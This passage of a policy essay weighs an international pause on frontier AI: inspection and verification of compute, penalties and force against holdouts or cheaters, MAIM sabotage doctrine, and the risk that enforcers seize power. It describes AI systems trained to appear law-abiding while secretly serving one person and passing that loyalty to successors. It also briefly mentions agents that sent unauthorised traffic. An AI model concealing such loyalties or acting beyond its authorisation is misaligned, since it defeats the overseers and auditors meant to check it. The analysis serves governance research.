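The inspectors would not need to check everything. If an operator had falsified a fraction p of its records, k random checks would find at least one false record with probability

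1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would expose the fraud 96% of the time, however much data the site handled.

The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, provided that inspectors made sure there were no other connections, but it would not directly prevent the work itself. Both sides would still have to trust the facility that examines the data, and Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order". Checking a record may also mean rerunning the work, and AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice.

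Another approach would build the checks into the hardware. A secure processor next to each AI chip could check that the chip was doing what its owner had declared, and a sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider framework as at an early design stage.

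A pause that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people with access to buildings and records, and governments would have to accept that some secrets would leak. The better tools are late partly because few people have worked on them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The two governments could test one together before either agreed to a pause.

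## What would happen to those who refuse or cheat?

If inspectors found a hidden data centre, the other parties to a pause would have to decide how to respond. They would face a similar decision about a holdout, a state or company that could build frontier AI but refuses to join. A response that is fair to a cheater can be coercive to a holdout, because only the cheater has broken a promise.

### Where coercion begins

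Governments could respond in at least seven ways, listed here from mildest to harshest.

| Response | Used on a holdout | Used on a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Not coercive | Not coercive |
| Benefits reserved for members | Not coercive, since it loses nothing | Gives it something to lose |
| Loss of those benefits | It has none to lose | A penalty it accepted on joining |
| Refusal to sell chips | Coercive if it could buy them before | A penalty it accepted on joining |
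| Trade sanctions | Coercive | Coercive, but a clean pause could use them |
| Cyber sabotage | Coercive | Coercive, and close to armed force |
| Armed attack | Coercive, and never clean | Coercive, and never clean |

The middle column compares the holdout's position with what it would have been if nobody had agreed to pause. An offer that leaves a state at least that well off is not coercive, however hard it is to refuse. By that standard, coercion begins when members stop selling chips to a state that used to buy them. Some people would count only harsher measures as coercion, on the grounds that sellers have no obligation to sell. The buyer, which may have built an industry on those chips, will probably disagree. The dispute over American chip controls on China is partly about this.

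Others judge action against a holdout by what the holdout is doing. Three analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a state with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else. They see the racing state as the one coercing others, and sabotage as a way to keep some balance of power. Whether they are right depends on a forecast of what the project would do. Its neighbours have a strong claim to self-defence if it really would give one government control of the world or kill everyone by accident, but not if it would only produce a somewhat better commercial chatbot.

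### How the MIRI draft treats outsiders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes nearly the full range of measures against those who refuse or cheat. Only members may own or run AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and members must keep this equipment from non-members.

Each member also "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent prohibited projects in non-member states. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that this does not oblige members to enforce the ban against non-members. A member could therefore stay out of an attack on a data centre in a non-member state, but it might break the treaty by closing its airspace to the aircraft. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less. Its nuclear-armed members promise not to help other countries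 get the bomb, but they have no duty to avoid impeding a state that tries to stop those countries.

The draft calls its harshest measures Protective Actions. Outside emergencies, members must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. Other members may not retaliate.

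A holdout could become a target long before it got near superintelligence. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and even a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training run would exceed those limits. Force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state would judge that itself, without asking the Executive Council first. The council would review each action afterwards, but its decisions need both American and Chinese consent, so either government could abuse these powers by blocking a finding against itself.

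A member suspected of cheating has five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. A member that leaves the treaty can still face force if it starts a prohibited project.

Scher and colleagues write this down because they think clear threats deter better than vague ones, and because a written rule can set limits. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time, so we can learn little from these cases about what would follow an attack on a country that has them.

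### If one holdout is enough

The case for keeping force available starts from the claim that a single reckless project could kill everyone. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. People generally count the treaty as a success, but with superintelligence, four exceptions could be fatal. In a post on LessWrong, MIRI adds that a partial pause might even raise the risk, because cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones took the lead. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on anyone else, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, so proponents conclude that someone must be able to destroy a rogue project's data centre if everything else fails. In a 2023 *Time* article quoted in MIRI's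 *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Attacking a holdout's AI project is worthwhile only if the attack would work and the war it might start is less dangerous than the project. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and a strike would halve that. If nuclear war is a tenth as bad as extinction, the strike is worthwhile as long as its chance of starting such a war is below 50%. If the project's chance of causing extinction is only 1%, the limit falls to 5%. People who fear war equally can therefore disagree about using force because they estimate the risk from AI differently.

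The need for force also depends on which country holds out. The LessWrong post argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Force would rarely be needed against such a country. The case for force is stronger against a holdout that could make its own chips, but that country would probably be a major power, and quite likely a nuclear one, which would make using force more dangerous.

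### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain superintelligence that could begin without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance, and none would make such a bid because each would expect to be sabotaged.

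Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage would begin with covert interference in training and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The powers would explain these steps to each other beforehand to give a rival chances to back down. They would also build data centres far from cities and let each other see more of what happened inside. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

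This requires four things to be true:

- Superintelligence would give its only owner overwhelming power, or escape human control, so rivals could not tolerate the project.
- Governments understand this and would act on it.
- They could recognise a dangerous project in time.
- They could stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think they could for now, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and chip supply chains are fragile.

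*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries may end up deterring each other's AI projects with the threat of sabotage, even if nobody adopts this as a policy. The threat alone might persuade countries to police themselves, but the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and was able to sabotage them. The paper's historical examples include American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, which did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

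Most critics worry about escalation. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND analysts, does not find the threat credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland only with nuclear weapons. The analysts warned that if both sides did take the threat seriously, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But it adds that they might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger could also grow as companies improve their security, because once projects can resist hackers and saboteurs,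 only the threat of missiles is left, according to *Against racing to AGI*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps make them easier to manage. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to race, but it is weaker against the case for a pause, which would end the race if it held.

**Weakness** is a separate problem. The RAND analysts observed that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, finishing the project is worth V and attempting it costs c, then trying pays whenever

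(1 − s)V > c.

If finishing an AI project is worth 100 times what the attempt costs, sabotage has to succeed at least 99% of the time to deter anyone. *Refining MAIM* argues that sabotage is unlikely to come close to that rate. Developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The essay also describes war games in which the United States and China keep sabotaging each other but both continue to develop AI, only more slowly.

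To deter a rival more effectively, a government would have to threaten other things the rival values, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only causes delay. The rival would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and if it ignored every warning, other states would know that it did not intend to stop.

Cheating would often be hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI closely for years. A false alarm could also start a war. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack.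 Each side would also have a reason to strike first, because it would know that the other might strike on bad information.

Better access would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja think threats could persuade rivals to grant it. *Refining MAIM* calls this circular, because a government would need that access to know when to carry out its threat. A pause that began with inspections would avoid this problem.

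**Red lines** are the last difficulty. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond, and that a developer could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. The events of 2026 support the objection. Anthropic changed its own account of how close self-improvement was between June and September, and China's military would have had trouble telling which week the line was crossed.

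Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a rise in the share of research done by AI is gradual and mostly invisible to outsiders.

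Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. That promise would suit a pause well, but the rest of the plan would not. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI and to hide and disperse its AI infrastructure, which would make chips harder to bomb but also harder for inspectors to find.

### A club with one penalty

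If the countries in a pause ruled out force, they would have to make joining more attractive than staying out. MIRI's LessWrong post suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, giving poorer countries technical help, and having the richest members pay for most of the early monitoring. It pairs these benefits with penalties for outsiders, including import bans on their AI services. A coalition could offer the benefits without the penalties, which would make it gentler than the Montreal Protocol, which threatened a trade ban. If a member broke the rules, the others' only remedy would be to resume development.

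Benefits would also discourage members from cheating, because a member caught cheating would lose them. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, if the agreement's value to a cheater rose from 10 to 15, the chance of detection that inspectors need in each period would fall from 38% to 17%. A club that gave its members more benefits could therefore manage with less intrusive inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a related result, that two powers can sustain voluntary cooperation as long as the monitoring they need costs no more than either power gains from cooperating.

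#### A small state with few chips

Suppose a small state owns 390 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025, would take it more than eight years. Better algorithms would shorten that, but the club's members would have stopped developing and publishing them, so the state would have to find them itself. Its chips would also wear out. Membership would give it access to far more computing power than it owns, so it would gain little by refusing, and the pause could probably survive its refusal.

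Such a state could do more damage by hosting researchers from member countries. The LessWrong post warns that members might secretly move their research abroad, and that even a few leading researchers who relocated could greatly strengthen a foreign project. Members can prevent much of this by regulating their own people, as the MIRI draft does with a research ban that applies to members' citizens and companies wherever they work. The host state keeps its independence, but a researcher who moves there may risk arrest by going home.

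Members could not sell a holdout unlimited chips, or it might buy enough to reach the frontier. A mild solution would be to sell chips for any site that inspectors can monitor, whether or not its government has joined. The MIRI draft doesn't allow this, since it reserves such chips for members. Under the milder rule, a holdout could keep buying chips without joining, but a little coercion would remain, because one that used to buy freely would be worse off.

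#### A major power with its own chip industry

A major power that makes its own chips has less need for the club's chips, and it might win the race while everyone else paused. In the earlier example of two rivals, at the lowest level of danger, racing alone is worth 80 and a mutual pause only 57. But if the members would resume as soon as they saw the holdout racing, it could not race alone for long. It would then be choosing between pausing together, worth 57, and racing together, worth 42, so it would do better to join even without extra benefits.

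A power that expects to win is harder to recruit. If it gives itself a three-in-four chance of winning, a race is worth 80 to it before allowing for catastrophe. It would accept an agreement worth 57 only if it thought a race carried at least a 29% risk of catastrophe. Adding shared benefits worth 15 would lower that threshold to 10%. Generous terms can therefore win over a power that takes the danger fairly seriously, but are unlikely to win over one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

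Resuming development is also an odd penalty, because it endangers the members as much as the holdout. People who paused because they thought superintelligence might kill everyone would be threatening to help build it. At the highest level of danger in the worked example, a side gets 9 by racing and 10 by letting its rival race alone, so it would not carry out the threat. The threat to resume is most believable when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. It also works only if members keep the staff and chips to start again quickly.

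China is currently somewhere between the two cases, because its chip industry is still too small for it to dismiss an offer of monitored chips. As Chinese production grows, a club would have to rely more on the shared fear of a race.

### The price of renouncing force

Without force, a pause would have to tolerate some small holdouts and would end if a major power raced for long. If the United States and China both joined, then by Scher and colleagues' estimate they would have a couple of years before the next developer caught up, though refusing to sell it unmonitored chips could lengthen that. Secret projects may end the pause sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which two countries can sustain voluntary cooperation for just under 19 months. Compute keeps growing while both comply, so a hidden project could reach the frozen frontier in less and less time.

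Members could reduce the number of holdouts by narrowing the pause. If the training limit were 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, far fewer organisations would have enough chips to break it, and violations would be easier to detect. But the higher limit would also permit a lot more development.

Anyone who thinks one unsafe project anywhere will probably kill everyone should find these terms unacceptable. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from a race between the few largest developers could accept them more easily, because a pause among those few could be worth having even if it lasted only two years.

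## Who would control the pause, and what would stop them abusing it?

Even a two-year pause covering only a few developers would need people to run it. They would know where the world's AI chips were and would decide who could use them and for what. They could abuse at least five of their powers.

| Power | Who could hold it | How the holder could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing everyone's compute | An international inspectorate, or rival governments inspecting each other | Spying on foreign companies and armies, or on critics at home |
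| Licensing exceptions | A technical body or national regulators | Favouring friendly companies and starving their competitors |
| Holding the most capable paused models | The companies that trained them, a government or a shared custodian | Using them secretly for hacking, weapons design or political strategy |
| Declaring a breach | A council of members, a court or an independent panel | Accusing a rival falsely, or clearing an ally |
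| Deciding when to resume | The founding governments, all members or an outside panel | Waiting until its own companies are ready, or never letting go |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives most of these powers to its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council appoints the head of the Technical Body for a four-year term and can recall them early, and its members pay the regular budget. The inspectors would therefore depend on the two governments whose companies they inspected most. Other treaty members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their proposals.

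The draft is unclear about who could obtain the models. Under one article, no member will receive a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. This seems to conflict with the rule that inspectors pass everything they receive, which can include copies of models, to Washington and Beijing. The most capable models would predate the agreement and stay with their owners. One of them might be a finished model that the public had never used, as GPT-6.1 Astra was when OpenAI shelved it.

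### The case that a pause concentrates power

**Surveillance** is the first worry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers the hypothesis that beyond some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly destroy itself unless governments get much better at policing their own people and at cooperating with one another. In one example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to use it, governments would have to stop every attempt before it started. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, software that watches the feeds, and officers ready to step in. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

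Frontier AI does not call for that kind of surveillance today, because the largest training runs take many thousands of chips. Bostrom treats a danger that only states can create as a separate problem, which watching citizens does little to solve. But if better algorithms kept reducing the hardware needed, AI could become a danger that many more people could create, and inspectors would have to watch more of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If the ban on research failed, a regime that began by keeping track of the 5,000 could end up with a reason to watch the millions.

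The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, he also warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom concedes that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, one that other reasons can outweigh. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss this. The commenter reads Bostrom as calling mass surveillance necessary only for something like a pathogen that would let one person kill billions. Someone who wants a pause on large training runs can therefore consistently reject the camera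 tags, but needs to say in advance how far the monitoring may spread.

**Incumbents** would also gain. Companies with the best models when the pause began would keep their lead, because nobody could lawfully train better ones. A new company would have to stay under the treaty's training limit, while its established competitors went on selling much larger models from before the pause. Critics of a private slowdown already call it a cartel, and a treaty would give the same companies legal protection from new competitors. Licensing requirements could make this worse, since large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and auditors. Governments could reduce the advantage by making the owners license their models to competitors on equal terms, though the owners would fight it.

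Other countries might object most to a condominium, or joint rule by two powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China already lead in AI, and that the council they propose could admit more members later. But either of the two countries could veto a new member. A country such as India or Brazil would have to let American and Chinese officials interview its scientists, under rules it had no vote on.

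The most serious risk is that the **enforcer** might secretly keep developing AI. If it did so for two years while everyone else had stopped, its competitors would be two years behind, whereas a company that tries to misuse its lead in a race might face competitors only six months behind.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain what someone might do with such a lead in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AI more capable than human experts could remove that check in three ways:

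- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only the leader. A head of state could demand this of military robots on the grounds that the head of state commands the army.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a system to appear law-abiding while it serves one person. If the system then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, perhaps until it reaches the armed forces.
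- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign.

Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out, so the plotters would not need to control a whole army. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater if a single project leads the field. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the project they were auditing, so they might miss a secret loyalty, and no rival would have AI good enough to monitor it. A hidden project inside an enforcing government would have both advantages, and nobody would know to audit it.

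The same problem could return when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait to lift the limits until there is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If that were the only project allowed, whoever ran it would have the lead that Forethought fears.

### The case that a race concentrates it more

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argue that a race would probably leave a handful of people at a private company in control of superintelligence, with little public oversight and possibly no way for anyone to remove them.

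Forethought gives reasons to expect a race to end that way. Training costs keep rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. Once AI does the research, the first company to automate it may pull away from the rest. Power could also become concentrated inside that company. Hundreds of researchers now need access to the newest models, and any of them might object to what they see. If AI replaced those researchers, only a few executives might know what the company had built.

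Scher and colleagues also point out that many of the powers they want already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons. But the history of such powers should discourage anyone who expects powers over AI to fade away when the danger passes. The law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it dates from 1946 and is still in force, though it may well be justified, since the weapons are still dangerous. The United States also classed encryption as a military item, and restricted private work on it on those grounds, until 1996.

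Evidence about both races and regulators would help decide between the two views. The argument that a race concentrates power gets stronger if the leading company's advantage grows as AI takes over its research, and weaker if competitors keep catching up within months, as they have so far. Governments could test the fear of a pause before anyone signs a treaty by running a small trial inspection scheme. They could see whether it published findings against its own sponsors, whether its emergency orders lapsed on time, and whether the number of people it monitored grew.

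How long the pause lasts also matters. Let *a* be the yearly chance that the people running a pause use it to seize lasting power, *n* its length in years, and *r* the chance that someone seizes power through AI after it ends. The total risk is

1 − (1 − a)^n × (1 − r).

Suppose an unrestrained race carries a 6% risk and running a pause carries a 1% risk each year. A five-year pause then carries a risk of about 4.9%, so its total risk is lower than the race's only if the risk afterwards is below about 1.2%. If the pause lasts longer than a little over six years, it is riskier than the race even if everything that follows is perfectly safe. If safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.2%, a five-year pause has a lower total risk as long as the later risk is below about 5%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger of losing control of AI, which is the main reason for pausing. But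 they show that a long pause needs much better safeguards than a short one, and that a pause which only postpones the race slightly increases this particular risk.

### Dividing the work

Scher and colleagues mention control by several countries, narrow authority and openness as safeguards. The most important choice is probably whether to have a single enforcer. Under the INF Treaty and the later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, each side checked the other, and no world body held power over both. The draft AI treaty keeps part of this arrangement, because the United States and China would each run their own checks alongside the shared inspectorate.

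Mutual inspection works well between rivals because each has a strong motive to find the other's secret projects. It protects third countries less well, because the two inspectors might agree to overlook each other's violations. Adding inspectors from other countries would make such a deal harder. They should visit the enforcers' own laboratories and military sites under the same rules as everyone else's. The alternative is for each government to vouch for its own projects. The American aviation regulator tried something similar when it let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people.

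The five powers also don't have to belong to one body. An inspectorate could count chips without deciding who gets a licence. A separate panel, with no members from the accuser or the accused, could rule on breaches. This arrangement would be slower than the draft's council, which matters if a secret project needs only weeks to finish. The panel could allow a short emergency halt while it considered the evidence.

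The paused models need a different arrangement. Forethought thinks the worst outcome is for one person or group to have sole access to a dangerous capability, but giving everyone access could help terrorists. It recommends sharing each capability with as many people as is safe:

- AI that is good at hacking would go first to those who protect important computer systems.
- AI that can do AI research would go to auditors as well as employees.
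- Political and strategic advice would usually go to everyone.
- Several parts of government would oversee AI that can design weapons.

For a pause, this suggests that no one person should be able to run an unreleased model. Several people from different organisations would have to approve each use, and a log would record it. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends and storing copies of the fingerprint in several places. If the fingerprint later changed, outsiders would know someone had altered the model. They would still need other checks to find out whether someone had copied it.

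**Narrow mandates** would limit how inspectors could use what they learned. The International Atomic Energy Agency binds its staff to secrecy, and those who leak can face criminal penalties. An AI inspectorate could go further and forbid governments to use inspection records for tax, trade or ordinary policing. The draft treaty's limits are loose, because the Technical Body could itself redraw the line between permitted and forbidden research unless the United States or China objected. It would be safer to let officials relax restrictions on their own but require a member vote to extend them.

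Forethought acknowledges that someone determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. It thinks they would still help, because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, and removing a safeguard attracts attention. Leaders also have a reason to accept the safeguards now, because none of them yet knows who would be in a position to stage a coup.

### Naming who can say no

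A safeguard works only if someone has the authority to apply it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that AI companies publish who can stop them, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It puts three questions to every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI: who inside can stop a project, and who answers for letting it go ahead; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

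An acceptable answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement takes effect, and include a number others can check, such as how many decisions changed after an objection. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or state that there hasn't been one. Before each important decision, the company would record the evidence, the objections and the person responsible. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. Employees who objected would stay anonymous, but anyone who overruled a warning would be named.

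A company could publish all this without waiting for its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want two figures for each new model: how long it took to build, and how long independent reviewers took to finish a review they had defined beforehand. The second figure matters because a right to say no is useless if the warning comes too late. Before the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the agents in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

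The next step would be a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop a company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a test environment. METR has no such power at Anthropic. All the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own. An emergency stop would be short unless an independent body extended it. The company could appeal quickly, and the supervisor would publish the name of anyone who overrode a stop, and the reason. The stops would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so the first to volunteer would not have to stop alone.

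Most of this would also suit a pause's own regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA's rule that the team checking its most critical software must have independent technical work, management and funding. The draft treaty's Technical Body does not meet that standard, because the governments it checks appoint its head and fund it. Under a better arrangement, it would publish every decision to grant or refuse a licence, with reasons, and a small country or company could appeal to people who had not made the decision.

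The regulator would also have to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to also record their decisions not to act. They admit that a supervisor would still rely on the company for access and often for expertise, and that a company facing a costly stop could abandon the contract or move the work abroad. They think a law would ultimately be needed. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in seeing it adopted.

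**Automatic expiry** is the simplest protection against powers lasting longer than they are needed. The draft treaty sets a 30-day limit on emergency changes, and similar time limits could apply to every licence, every list of monitored researchers and every secret order. But if the main limits on training also expired, either founder could end the pause just by declining to renew them, so expiry suits surveillance powers better than it suits the training limits.

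### What has the public agreed to?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This suggests that a slowdown would not be imposed on a reluctant country by a few worried experts. But a person can think AI is moving too fast and still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or to a ban on research. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous, so people elsewhere could see a pause with American support as the product of a rich country's anxiety.

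In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes asking people directly, through a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies are ordinary people chosen by lot, much like jurors, who have time to hear evidence and deliberate. Ireland and France have both used them.

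A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had explained how a worldwide process might work, in that case to write a set of principles for AI:

1. Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with each other online.
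3. Local and national assemblies take up the main questions, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the result.

Companies have already tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But the first step would rely on the companies whose power is in question. Landemore concedes that their users do not represent humanity and that it would be hard to see how the models turned opinions into a text. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The later steps are meant to correct these faults, but they would take years. No court could enforce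 the result, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but are a poor choice for diagnosing an urgent technical incident because they work slowly. In a pause, an assembly could therefore decide how much surveillance is acceptable and whether to renew it, while inspectors decide whether a data centre has broken the rules. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the broader objection that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on small groups chosen by lot and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after a few months, so parties, unions, newspapers and campaign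 groups would be needed to watch a powerful regulator for ten years.

China would be the hardest place to hold a free assembly on the national AI programme or to have a press that reports on how the government uses inspection records, because its government censors political debate and is unlikely to allow either. Public consent could restrain the American half of a pause much more than the Chinese half, and other countries would have to rely mostly on inspectors for the Chinese half.

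## What AI work could continue?

A pause should stop only work that makes general-purpose models more capable. Other current AI work falls roughly into three groups, all of which could continue: using existing models, building narrow systems for jobs such as forecasting the weather or reading medical scans, and safety research. A limit on training compute does not exactly separate the work that should stop from the work that could continue, so MIRI's draft treaty adds other rules to correct for this.

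| Kind of work | Under a compute limit alone | What the MIRI draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models | Continues | Operators must switch off chips that inspectors cannot check |
| Narrow systems | Continue, unless training is very large | Possible exemptions, even above the limit |
| Safety research | Continues on existing models and small new ones | Possible exemptions for safety evaluations |
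| Raising general capability | Large training runs stop, but better algorithms continue | A ban on the research too |

Ordinary customers would notice little at first, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Growth would be harder, because the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could cap the yearly production of AI chips, leaving enough to replace worn-out ones and allow modest expansion. If demand for existing models kept rising quickly, prices would probably rise too.

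People could also get more out of an old model without retraining it, by giving it better instructions or tools. The draft is unclear about whether the pause would allow this, because its definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting but its commentary would restrict advances in the algorithms that run models. Someone who worked out how to organise a thousand copies of a model into an efficient research team could call that prompting, though it might speed up AI research more than a banned training run would.

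### Large but narrow, small but powerful

A compute limit can restrict models that have little to do with superintelligence. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more compute to train than the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. It generates proteins and cannot write software or run a business. A protein model could help someone design a toxin, but that is a reason for biosecurity rules, not for a pause aimed at superintelligence.

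An important advance can also come from a training run below the limit. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The larger model in their paper took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, several hundred times less than the smallest run the draft would require anyone to report. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. After another advance of that size, a developer who stayed just under the limit could build a model that would previously have needed about seven times as much compute.

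That is why the draft restricts research as well as training. Officials would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled work could continue under government monitoring. Researchers could ask officials how a project would be classified, and each government would provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries of forbidden results. Outside those categories, the draft encourages work on particular applications, including drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

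Projects could continue if they don't advance "general cognitive capabilities", but that will often be hard to judge. For example, a chemist who trains a model to plan experiments has built a narrow tool, but planning is a general skill.

The draft's technical body could approve training above the compute limit for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and anything else its head considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. ESM3 would probably qualify. A company could call its next general-purpose model a medical assistant to get an exemption. Officials could make this harder by tying each exemption to the training data. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot learn to write code, but one trained on medical journals and most of the internet can.

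An exemption for national security would be worse. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it could push AI work from companies into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight.

### Can safety researchers manage with existing models?

Some opponents of a pause say it would stall safety research, because people learn to make AI safe by studying real models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers who worried about advanced AI had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They mostly wrote theory and ran small experiments, and critics think they achieved little.

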